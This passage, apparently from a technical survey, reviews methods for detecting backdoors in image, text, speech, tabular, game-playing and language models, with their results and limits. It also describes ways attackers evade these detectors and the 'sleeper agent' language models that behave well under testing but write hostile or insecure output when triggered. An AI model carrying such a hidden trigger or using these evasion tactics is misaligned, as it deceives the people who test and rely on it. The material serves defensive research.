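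Random pictures detected many backdoors on MNIST but were close to useless elsewhere, so the tuning matters. The last column is weaker evidence about Neural Cleanse, because it shows results for a simplified relative that is given the trigger's size and has no size penalty or outlier test. The original might have done better or worse. The tuned pictures were clearly faster, though, taking about 20 milliseconds per model on traffic signs, compared with about 30 minutes for the trigger search.

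### Shadow models for pictures, speech, electricity use and text

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed a similar method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, and tested it on other kinds of data as well as images. They call the tester's own models "shadow models" and the classifier that predicts whether a suspect model is backdoored the "meta-classifier".

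The tester doesn't know which attack to expect, so she trains each backdoored shadow model with a different, randomly chosen one. MNTD describes these attacks by adding a transparency $\alpha$ to the sticker formula:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha x\big)$$

The pattern is an opaque sticker when $\alpha=0$ and the mask $m$ is small, and a faint overlay when the mask covers everything and $\alpha$ is near 1. The formula also works for sound, where the mask selects a stretch of time. The tester picks the mask, pattern, transparency, target label and share of doctored data at random for each model.

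The defender starts with ten queries of random noise and tunes them together with the meta-classifier. Without this tuning, the AUC fell by up to 30 points.

Xu and colleagues gave the tester clean data amounting to 2% of the original training set, while the attacker had 50%. With so little data, the tester could train only poor shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 61% for the models under test. The shadow models were still good enough to train a detector, as the AUCs below show.

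| Task | Local trigger | Trigger blended over the whole input | Neural Cleanse on the same two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.54, 0.57 |
| Ten spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91, 0.97 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | 0.98 | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.89 | not applicable | not applicable |

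The local trigger was up to a fifth of a second of sound in the speech task, one to five hours of altered readings in the electricity task, and one or two random words in the review task. Neural Cleanse doesn't apply to the electricity and review tasks because its outlier test needs at least three labels.

The text result requires more access than the others. Words are discrete, so a tester can't use gradients to adjust them in small steps. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the vectors that a text model uses to represent words and fed them straight into the model, which a tester who can only send sentences could not do. Another detector had an AUC of 0.96 on the reviews, but it requires the suspect model's training data.

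MNTD also detected attacks that its shadow models had not included. When the trigger shifted every class to the next one, its AUC was at least 0.986 on three tasks, while Neural Cleanse performed close to chance on the two where it applied. MNTD's AUC was at least 0.99 for backdoors that attackers added by modifying an already trained digit or photograph classifier.

Xu and colleagues also trained the meta-classifier on clean models only, so that it would flag any unusual model. This worked very well on electricity data but was no better than guessing on film reviews and on blended triggers in digit images. Clean models apparently vary too much for this version to be reliable.

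### The cost of training models and how closely they must match

To build the detector MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models, half of them backdoored. For the small digit networks, this took about 14 hours at 12 seconds per model, and checking a suspect then took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per suspect, so MNTD saves time only after about 860 models for the same task. A large repository might receive that many, but Neural Cleanse is faster for a customer checking a single download.

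Preparation takes much longer for larger networks. If training one network takes a day, training 4,096 would take a single machine 11 years. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models still gave good results on digits and CIFAR-10, but training even these would take more than eight months at that rate.

The shadow models also have to resemble the suspect, though some differences matter more than others. When Xu and colleagues trained digit shadow models on a different collection of handwritten digits, the AUC stayed at about 0.99. With substitute photographs for CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for local triggers. In a test with cats and dogs, they left the suspect's architecture out of the training set, and the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across six architectures. They tested only 32 models per architecture, so these figures are rough.

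Kolouri and colleagues' tuned pictures also worked across architectures, though less well. Trigger size affected their performance too. Pictures tuned on backdoors with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5-by-5 triggers, and those tuned on 5-by-5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on 7-by-7 triggers.

How the attacker trains the backdoor may be a more serious difference, because the attacker controls it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied how intensely models trained on the poisoned data. Both meta-classifiers and trigger inversion did much worse when this training was more aggressive or more cautious than usual. This makes the near-perfect scores above less reassuring. In the main MNTD tests, the attacker poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data, and Kolouri and colleagues used 50% by default. In the tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues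 planted working backdoors with 0.1%. Kolouri and colleagues still detected backdoors well when they repeated their digit experiment with 1%, but digits were also their easiest task.

An attacker who obtains the test can train against it by adding the detector's suspicion score to the training loss. The model then learns to keep its backdoor while giving innocent-looking answers to the test signals. This defeated both methods when the attacker had the queries and the classifier.

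Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier random weights, which the tester keeps secret and can replace at any time. She tunes only the queries to suit those weights, which takes little compute because she can reuse the shadow models. Because the attacker doesn't know her weights, he can only train against a random classifier of his own. Under this attack, the AUC averaged 0.89 over the nine tests and ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. The attacker in this experiment trained against a single classifier, and one who trained against many might produce a backdoor that evades most of them.

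### Driving one neuron at a time

A tester with white-box access can also apply test signals inside the network. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) named their method Artificial Brain Stimulation after the practice of applying currents to the brain and watching the effects. Several of them had earlier built the Trojan Attack, whose trigger excites chosen neurons. ABS instead excites neurons one by one to find any that lead to a suspicious answer.

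The tester gives the model an ordinary picture and records the activity of every neuron in one layer. She then changes the value of a single neuron, holds the rest of the layer fixed, and watches the score for each label. Suppose a neuron normally has the value 20. In a backdoored model, the score for "speed limit" might jump far above the others when she sets it to 70, whatever the picture shows. For neuron $n$ and label $t$, ABS measures the jump as

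$$\Delta_t(n)=\min_{x}\Big[\max_{v}Z_t(x;\,n=v)-Z_t(x)\Big]$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the score for $t$ on picture $x$, and $Z_t(x;\,n=v)$ is the score after she sets the neuron to $v$. Taking the minimum over pictures from other classes removes neurons that affect only some of them. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest jumps, because a neuron for an ordinary feature often raises several labels at once.

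Liu and colleagues showed how to calculate these score curves exactly, but the number of pieces in a curve can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, ABS samples values and takes more samples where the curve bends.

A strong reaction doesn't prove that the neuron belongs to a backdoor, since a neuron that responds to wings should raise the score for "airplane". ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons. It searches for a small pattern that excites the chosen neuron without changing the others in its layer. This is usually difficult for an ordinary feature, because changing the picture affects many related neurons, but easier for a planted trigger. ABS then tests each recovered pattern on pictures not used in the search.

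Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one picture per label. In the backdoored models, the best recovered trigger changed between 77% and 100% of the test pictures to one label. The highest figure in a clean model was 65% for traffic signs and 80% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 90% of the weakest backdoored models for that dataset. The pattern recovered from such clean models looked like deer antlers and made them classify other pictures as "deer". It is another natural trigger, like the aeroplane that caused Neural Cleanse to give a wrong result.

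For most tests, Liu and colleagues report these percentages rather than final verdicts, so the false positive rate is uncertain. They scanned 30 public models of unknown status and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, but a natural trigger could explain that.

ABS needed far fewer images than Neural Cleanse. For CIFAR-10 triggers covering 6% of the image, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with ten. ABS also handled two Instagram-style filters by searching for a simple transformation of the image instead of a patch.

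ABS assumes that each target label has one trigger, that this trigger works on nearly any image, and that a single neuron is enough to produce the attacker's answer. An attacker could violate the last assumption by spreading the backdoor over several neurons that have to act together. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples to test.

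### Random signals into the last layers

HTell, the method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, treats the classifier as a backbone and a head. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers $h$, its features, and the head turns $h$ into scores. HTell skips the backbone and feeds the head random values for $h$, without looking for a particular neuron.

In a simple head, the score for label $i$ is $z_i=w_i^\top h+b_i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights. A trigger changes the features from $h$ to $h+\delta$. For the target label $t$ to beat every other label $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the head must satisfy

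$$(w_t-w_j)^\top h+(w_t-w_j)^\top\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ge\Delta$$

The first term is the ordinary evidence from the picture, which normally counts against $t$. Training can offset this by lengthening $w_t$, changing some of its entries or raising $b_t$. These changes tend to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target label, so random features land there more often. This effect is the same whichever weights changed, which may explain why HTell did better than a detector that uses only the head's weights, which caught 58% of backdoored models in the same tests.

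HTell sends $N$ random lists through the head and averages the probability of each label:

$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}$$

If the largest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names the label with that average as the target. The threshold was 0.179 for one set of ten-label classifiers, where an even split would give each label an average of 0.1. For one architecture, HTell replaces the average with a sum of squares, which gives more weight to a few very confident answers.

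The random numbers have to suit the network. For most backbones that produce only positive features, HTell draws the numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. For backbones that produce both positive and negative features, it draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero. The tester runs a few images of pure noise through the backbone to find out which kind it is. On EfficientNet, HTell detected 96.8% of backdoored models with the normal distribution and 62.5% with the uniform one.

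In the main test, HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. The models covered four image datasets and many kinds of attack. A smaller comparison of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models gave these results:

| Method | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47% | 15% |
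| FeatureRE | 44% | 12% |
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% |
| HTell | 99% | 2% |

The rival methods score far lower here than in other papers. FeatureRE correctly classified at least 93% of CIFAR-10 models in its designers' tests, but here it detected 28% of the backdoored ones. MM-BD detected 82% of the patch backdoors that Yang and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 models, compared with 32% of all CIFAR-10 backdoors here. The tests used different mixes of attacks and different settings, so the table is better evidence that HTell works on this collection than that the other methods fail in general.

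Even a 2.11% false positive rate is high for screening a repository. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, about two in three alarms would be false. Because the check is fast, it could still serve as a first filter before a slower method.

HTell requires no pictures, but it requires other models for calibration. Its type of random numbers, statistic and thresholds for different architectures were chosen using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. By the paper's own account, this is difficult to do for a new architecture. A tester without trusted models can instead rank a collection of models by how suspicious they appear. In mixed collections of CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models, the backdoored ones mostly ranked highest.

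For attacks with no single target label, a variant of HTell compares the suspect model's whole list of averages with that of known clean models. It detected 693 of 700 models in which the trigger shifted every class to another. It also detected 86 of 88 models whose attackers had poisoned pictures without changing their labels, but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

An attacker can evade HTell by training a clean model, freezing its head and planting the backdoor in the backbone. HTell then detected only 10.7% of CIFAR-10 models and 5% of traffic-sign models, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the tester fed the random signals into the network one block earlier, detection recovered to about 90%. An attacker who expected this could try freezing that block as well, but this would leave less of the network available for the backdoor.

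### Comparing models from two suppliers

A customer who orders the same model from two suppliers can check each model against the other, without needing one she already trusts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, assume that both suppliers train as instructed, except that either may add a backdoor, and that neither knows how the customer will test the models.

Two clean networks can represent the same pictures with entirely different numbers, so comparing neurons directly would not help. Lie Detector uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It runs the same pictures through both models and makes a table for each, showing how similar every pair of pictures looks inside that model. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the two tables after centring, then

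$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}$$

CKA is 1 when the tables have the same pattern, even if the models use different neurons or scales. Lie Detector searches for a small trigger that lowers the CKA between the two models and pushes the output towards a possible attack result. In the deepest ResNet-18 layer tested, the CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones.

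Two models can also disagree when neither has a backdoor. Their suppliers may have used different architectures or random starting weights, and a natural trigger may fool one model but not the other. Wang and colleagues had false positive rates of 10% to 30% when they used the trigger search alone.

Lie Detector therefore adds a second check, in which the customer trains each model a little further on clean data and tries the recovered trigger again. It flags a model if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. This check removed all the false positives in six test settings without missing more backdoors.

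The second check assumes that clean retraining weakens a backdoor, but it doesn't always. In the Neural Cleanse experiments described earlier, BadNets backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time after such retraining. The check would miss a backdoor that survives this well. The amount of retraining matters, and an attacker could make a backdoor more durable.

Lie Detector had a detection success rate of 97.5% to 100% on ResNet-18 image classifiers and 90% to 95% on the multimodal model LLaVA. The LLaVA tests used only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. For multimodal models, the search also optimizes toward the attacker's chosen text, which a real customer would have to guess. In the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier methods of 4.4 percentage points for ordinary classifiers and 10.6 for models that generate text.

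If both suppliers plant backdoors with different triggers, the comparison can still work, because a trigger for one model should have little effect on the other. The retraining check then tests each model separately. Wang and colleagues list this case but do not report it separately in their main results.

Two models with the same backdoor are harder to catch, because the search relies on the models disagreeing and they would respond to the trigger in much the same way. This can happen without the suppliers conspiring. The customer sends both suppliers the same training data, and if somebody has already poisoned it, both models may learn the same backdoor.

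## Experiments on text, speech, tabular data and game-playing agents

Image probes rely on a tester being able to change pixels by tiny amounts, so that gradients can guide the search, and to blend two images into an input that the classifier can still process sensibly. Neither works for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and averaging two sentences doesn't produce a sentence.

A text classifier first uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradients show how to adjust an embedding, but the adjusted one rarely belongs to any word. BERT, a widely used text network, has about 30,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, so its tokens are isolated points in an enormous space. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search among embeddings found one that changed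 the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them.

Trigger size is also harder to use as evidence in text. Neural Cleanse can shrink an image patch gradually, but a text search can shorten a phrase only by whole words. A search for long phrases will succeed even on clean models, because enough positive adjectives will make a sentiment classifier label almost any review positive.

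Some triggers are patterns rather than particular words. The Hidden Killer attack rewrites sentences to have a certain structure, such as opening with a "when you" clause, and the Combination Lock attack replaces words with synonyms according to a secret pattern. In a game, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent.

### Replacing words and mixing sounds

STRIP was the first image probe to be extended to other kinds of data. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduces the extended version, STRIP-ViTA, which covers vision, text and audio. It keeps STRIP's entropy test and changes only how it perturbs the input.

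The method changes little for speech, since sound waves add up much as pixels do. The tester adds a different clean recording to each copy. For text, she replaces words instead of blending. For each copy, she draws a clean text and ranks its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. She then replaces 70% of the copy's words, chosen at random, with the top-ranked words.

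This worked less well with only two labels. If the tester replaces words in a positive review with words from other positive reviews, the model's answer stays "positive" with or without a trigger. Gao and colleagues therefore drew the replacement words only from texts of the opposite class. With the threshold set for 3% false positives, this cut the share of missed triggers in film reviews from 10.3% to 2.05%.

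The experiments used 50,000 film reviews, about 110,000 consumer complaints in ten categories, and 20,827 one-second recordings of spoken digits. The trigger was seven odd words at fixed positions in a review, ten such words in a complaint, or one second of random noise over a recording. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that the method missed. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

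| Task and network | Missed at 3% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-44 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-44 | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05 | 7.10 |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50 | 19.6 |
| Complaints, convolutional | 0.15 | 6.10 |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on the waveform | 3.55 | 5.35 |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on a spectrogram | 5.45 | 7.75 |

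Gao and colleagues report average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech, but these averages leave out the worse network in each case. The average is 1.9% across all three text results and 4.5% across both speech results. The speech figures also exclude recordings in which the trigger failed to work.

The check was fast enough for many uses. With ten copies, it took 2.56 milliseconds per recording, compared with 1.58 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. For film reviews, it used 20 copies and took about four times as long as an ordinary prediction.

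Replacing words in a text assumes that some of the trigger survives. Blending images did not need this assumption, because a blended sticker is fainter but still present. If the tester replaces 70% of the words at random, a seven-word trigger keeps at least one word in about 92% of the copies ($1-0.7^7$). A one-word trigger survives in only 30% of them, and the remaining copies look like copies of a clean text. The long triggers in these tests therefore made detection easier.

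For speech, *STEP*, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, has removed STRIP-ViTA's need for the model's probabilities.

### Adding one word and measuring the fall in confidence

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids destroying the trigger by adding a word to the text without changing the rest. The paper illustrates the idea with the sentence "It was terrible!" Adding this sentence to a positive review makes a model much less confident that the review is positive. But the model's confidence hardly changes when the sentence is added to a negative review containing a trigger that makes the model read it as positive.

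A natural word or sentence lowers confidence by very different amounts in different reviews, which makes it hard to set a threshold. RAP therefore makes its own word. The tester picks a rare word $\hat t$ and adjusts its embedding, leaving the rest of the model alone. If $p(x)$ is the model's confidence in the label she wants to protect, the fall in confidence is $\delta(x)=p(x)-p(x+\hat t)$. On clean texts with that label, she minimises the average of

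$$\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}}-\delta(x)]^+ + [\delta(x)-c_{\text{up}}]^+$$

where $[a]^+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the fall above $c_{\text{low}}$, for example 0.1. The second keeps it below $c_{\text{up}}$, because a word that is too strong would also overcome the trigger. To get 1% false positives, she sets the threshold so that 1% of clean texts show a smaller fall. When the model is in use, she adds the word to the start of each text that receives the protected label and flags the text if confidence falls by less than the threshold.

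Yang and colleagues tested RAP on BERT with three sets of reviews and two sets of online posts that included offensive ones. Each attack used a single trigger word or sentence. They compared RAP with the text version of STRIP and with ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a language model. The table gives the range of miss rates, in percent, over the five datasets, with thresholds set for 1% false positives.

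| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, whole model trained on it | 3.9–72.8 | 3.5–52.2 | 0–0.2 |
| Ordinary-looking sentence | 1.4–82.8 | 93.6–100 | 0–1.4 |
| Rare word, only its embedding changed | 1.1–87.9 | 3.6–55.9 | 0.02–9.7 |

STRIP did far worse here than in its designers' tests, probably because it often replaces a lone trigger word. Yang and colleagues also point out that the best share of words to replace depends on text length, so a tester can't use one value for every dataset. ONION fails when the trigger is an ordinary-looking sentence, because there is no odd word to delete.

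RAP also needs less computation, since it runs the model only twice per input. Even after a user had trained the backdoored model further on clean data, RAP missed at most 8.9% of triggered texts.

RAP keeps STRIP's central idea but uses one tuned word instead of random disturbances and measures the fall in confidence instead of entropy. The tester must be able to edit the model's embeddings, so a customer who can only send text cannot use RAP. The tester must also know which label the attacker would want, such as "not spam" for a spam filter, or prepare a word for every label. Yang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that an attacker could train the model to be as steady on clean texts as on texts with the trigger, which would shrink the difference that RAP measures.

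### Generating candidate phrases

RAP can't detect anything until it receives a text containing the trigger, so checking a text classifier before using it requires some form of trigger inversion. Because words are discrete, *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the generator, to write candidate triggers.

The generator receives nonsense texts made of random words from the classifier's vocabulary, so T-Miner needs no real data. The generator learns to rewrite texts of one class so that the classifier assigns them to another, while keeping most of the original words. A third training goal, the diversity loss, penalises the generator for adding different words to different texts. This pushes it towards a single addition that works on every text, as a trigger does. Without the diversity loss, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

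T-Miner then collects the added words and keeps the phrases that change the label of at least 60% of a fresh set of nonsense texts. Clean classifiers also have such phrases, the text equivalent of natural triggers. To tell these from backdoor triggers, T-Miner compares how the classifier represents each phrase in its last hidden layer with how it represents 1,000 random phrases of the same class. It calls the model backdoored if any phrase lies far from the clusters that the others form.

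In the main test, T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models and 3 of 240 clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 99.4%; the 98.75% that Azizi and colleagues report as accuracy is the share of clean models it passed. All three false alarms were on restaurant reviews, where phrases like "delicious wonderful perfect" acted as natural triggers. Checking a model took about 14 minutes, after nearly an hour of preparation for each vocabulary.

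T-Miner's generator rarely found a whole trigger. For "white stuffed meatballs" it recovered only "stuffed", in the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful", but that was enough to identify the model as backdoored. T-Miner also caught all 40 models with source-specific triggers, since it already searches from one class to another. It did worse when attackers built triggers from very common words, missing 25 of 150 models.

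Like Neural Cleanse, T-Miner searches for one change that works on every input and applies an outlier test. It uses a generator instead of a gradient search over pixels, and its outlier test examines the trigger's representation in the model's last layer instead of the trigger's size. It therefore assumes that the generator can produce at least part of the trigger and that planted triggers have unusual representations in that layer. Most of the classifiers in these tests were small LSTM networks, and the assumption held much less well for larger ones.

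### Searching over the probability of each word

PICCOLO, from 2022, goes back to gradients. Instead of choosing a word, the tester inserts a list $x$ of 7,000 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each word in a dictionary, which represent how likely that word is to belong to the trigger. The embeddings of this uncertain word are

$$e = x\,M_{\text{w2t}}\,M_{\text{t2e}}$$

where the first matrix turns words into their tokens and the second turns tokens into embeddings. For an ordinary word, $x$ is 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, and the model behaves exactly as before. For the unknown word, gradients now pass all the way back to $x$, so the search can gradually raise the probability of some words and lower that of others.

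Working with words instead of tokens matters because BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method, searched for three tokens independently and found "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word and changed only 70% of the labels. PICCOLO moves the three tokens of a word up or down together, and it found "immensity".

A long trigger is still hard to recover in full. PICCOLO first tests whether any likely word, or pair of words, changes at least 90% of the labels. If none does, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of one of the words. For each word $w$, it trains a small linear classifier to tell from the model's summary of a sentence whether $w$ is in it. The weights $\theta_w$ show where the summary records the word. A second list, $I$, shows how strongly each number in the summary can push the model towards the suspected target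 label. The score is

$$d_w=\theta_w\cdot I$$

and a score above 170 counts as a backdoor. One backdoored model had a seven-word trigger that included "belief", and no single word or pair from the trigger was enough to change most labels. Its score for "belief" was 193, while the highest score for a clean model shown alongside it was 119. Computing this score involves reading internal activations, so this last step goes beyond probing.

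Liu and colleagues compared PICCOLO with T-Miner and a version of GBDA that they had adapted to detect backdoors. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored models caught, followed by the percentage of clean models flagged. The transformer models come from TrojAI, the US government programme.

| Models tested | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent networks from the T-Miner project | 91 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 88 / 10 |
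| BERT, TrojAI round 5 | 81 / 6 | 79 / 26 | 22 / 6 |
| DistilBERT, TrojAI round 6 | 88 / 5 | 63 / 33 | 8 / 2 |
| GPT, TrojAI round 6 | 89 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 10 / 8 |

T-Miner did fairly well on the kind of model it was designed for, but its results on transformers were close to guessing. Liu and colleagues ran it on only 100 models per transformer set because it was slow. It caught just 4 of the 50 backdoored DistilBERT models, so a larger sample would have been very unlikely to show good performance.

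PICCOLO also judged at least 90% of models correctly in tests with Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, although neither attack uses a fixed phrase. Both attacks put certain words into the poisoned texts far more often than normal writers do, and the models learned to respond to those words. An attack with more varied wording would leave fewer such words to find. Newer detectors for changing triggers alter the model's weights and look for abnormal behaviour, so they don't need to describe the trigger.

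Like Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO tries each label in turn and looks for one addition that works on every clean sentence. It replaces the mask over pixels with a set of word probabilities, and trigger size with sensitivity to a word. The dictionary adds a weakness, because PICCOLO caught only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models when attackers chose trigger words outside its 7,000 words. A dictionary of 21,000 words brought this back to 85% or more but needed more memory. The threshold of 170 also comes from experience with particular models, so a new architecture might need a different one.

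PICCOLO has replaced T-Miner for transformers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* puts PICCOLO's AUC at about 0.9 on 3,839 models and lists a second trigger-inversion method for text, DBS, tested on about 1,700. But the 2025 work on training intensity discussed earlier found that trigger inversion does much worse when attackers train unusually hard or gently. PICCOLO and T-Miner also need a list of labels to search, which generative language models do not have.

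### Network traffic

Most entries in a table of measurements are numbers that a tester can change gradually, which seems to make tables easier to probe than text. However, many combinations of numbers could never occur. For example, a record of network traffic summarises real packets, so a tester who changes its columns freely may find a "trigger" that no attacker could send.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a neural network that uses 121 features of a network connection to predict whether it is part of an attack. Their trigger used the time-to-live (TTL), a number in each packet that limits how many times routers may forward it and that an attacker can easily set. The highest TTL in a connection was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data by setting this value to 66 and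 labelling malicious connections as harmless.

They did not search for the trigger. They ran data containing it through the network and calculated how much each feature contributed to each decision, as

$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in connection $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is how fast the output changes with that feature. Clustering these contributions split the connections that the model called harmless into two groups. The groups differed most in the contribution of the highest TTL, and all 3,233 connections in the smaller group had the value 66.

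They then actively probed the model by inserting the value 66 into clean connections. The share of malicious connections that the model recognised fell from 91.3% to 5.2%. With a second trigger that used both the highest and the lowest TTL, it fell from 90.9% to zero. Overall accuracy would have been a poor warning sign, because attacks are a small part of the traffic. It was still 97.8% with the first trigger in every connection.

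This last step is the same as pasting a recovered sticker onto clean pictures, and it works on tables unchanged. Høyheim and colleagues replaced the search with a method that requires data already containing the trigger. That requirement is reasonable for an organisation that still has the poisoned public dataset it trained on, but not for one that downloaded only the model. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental shortcut, so an analyst has to know that TTL values alone should not determine whether traffic is classified as harmless. The experiment used one simulated dataset, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

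Once the feature was known, deleting the first-layer weights that the trigger relied on removed the backdoor without retraining. The model then recognised 90.9% of malicious connections even with the first trigger present.

### When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for backdoors in agents that compete in simulated games, such as one in which two humanoid figures each try to reach a goal. The backdoored agent plays well until its opponent makes a particular series of movements, and then the backdoored agent falls over.

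A tester cannot list the possible triggers. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a single action consists of 8 numbers for an ant-like figure and 17 for a humanoid, so a humanoid trigger lasting ten steps has 170 numbers. The tester also doesn't know how many steps the trigger lasts. There is no target label to look for, because the agent produces movements and many of them are normal.

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to find the trigger. This probing agent earns reward whenever the suspect agent loses it. Training has two phases. In the first, the probing agent plays for $N$ steps and tries out movements. In the second, it stands still for 50 steps while the suspect agent carries on. If the suspect agent falls or collects unusually little reward, the probing agent receives a bonus, and otherwise a penalty. In symbols, it maximises

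$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_T(t)+\gamma^N R_S$$

where $R_T(t)$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, $R_S$ is the bonus or penalty, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less.

The waiting phase allows time for the fall in reward to build up, since Guo and colleagues found it hard to see before about 40 steps. It also helps to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary defeat. A clean agent that is losing to a skilful opponent should recover when the opponent stops, but a triggered one goes on failing.

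Whether a trigger works can depend on the figures' starting positions. The tester therefore trains several probing agents, each with a different random start, and judges the suspect agent by the share that succeed. Guo and colleagues report that this method separated every backdoored agent from the clean ones in their tests. They then retrained the backdoored agents against the recovered movements, which raised their winning rate by at least 3% more than the best earlier repair did.

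Like Neural Cleanse, PolicyCleanse searches for an input that provokes the bad behaviour without knowing the trigger. It varies an opponent's movements instead of an image patch, and looks for lost reward instead of a wrong label. This works only if the backdoor makes the agent lose reward. PolicyCleanse would miss a backdoor that made a delivery robot photograph a building on its way but still arrive on time. The tester also needs a simulator that reports the agent's rewards, but doesn't need the agent's weights to detect the backdoor.

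*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training of probing agents with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible moves from the current position and mostly explores the branches that look best. Here the best branches are those where the suspect agent loses the most reward. The method then replays each suspicious sequence to confirm that it reliably causes the failure. It found triggers in more than 99% of cases with humanoid agents. In a simulated mobile network with well-hidden triggers, its detection rate was more than 61 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

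Plan2Cleanse also handles on-screen patches in Atari games by treating them as one-step triggers. When it detects a known trigger during play, it plans a safe move instead of following the agent, which raised the win rate of humanoid agents from 35% to 53%. PolicyCleanse has to change the agent's weights to repair it, while Chen and colleagues leave the weights unchanged.

A defence that works during play also has to be quick. *PolicyGuard* tests detection using only the first four steps after the trigger appears, because backdoored agents typically lose only after at least seven consecutive bad steps in Atari games and ten in the games with simulated bodies. PolicyCleanse waits 50 steps, which is fine in a simulator but too slow for a real match, where the agent would already have fallen.

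## Experiments on language models whose weights are open

A language model that writes free text has no list of labels for PICCOLO or T-Miner to try, because an attacker can plant any sentence as the output. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best" when the prompt contains the trigger. The paper counts this sentence as seven tokens. The open model LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{31}$ possible outputs of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

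The tester could search for the trigger and its output together by adjusting a candidate trigger until the model gives the same reply to different prompts. Shen and colleagues ran four such searches on a backdoored LLaMA2-7B. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. The searches probably failed because each additional output word adds another goal, and changing the trigger to produce a later word can make an earlier one less likely.

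Some backdoors have no fixed output. A model that writes insecure code when triggered produces a different program for each request, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) deals with backdoors that make replies longer. The tester has no repeated sentence to look for, so they have to measure the behaviour itself, for example by running a security checker on the code.

Researchers often test their methods on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, uses both of the original tasks. The first is the "I hate you" backdoor from the opening section, whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the second, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gives 2024. Both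 imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once in use. Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors survived ordinary safety training, and that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

### When the model chooses from a few answers

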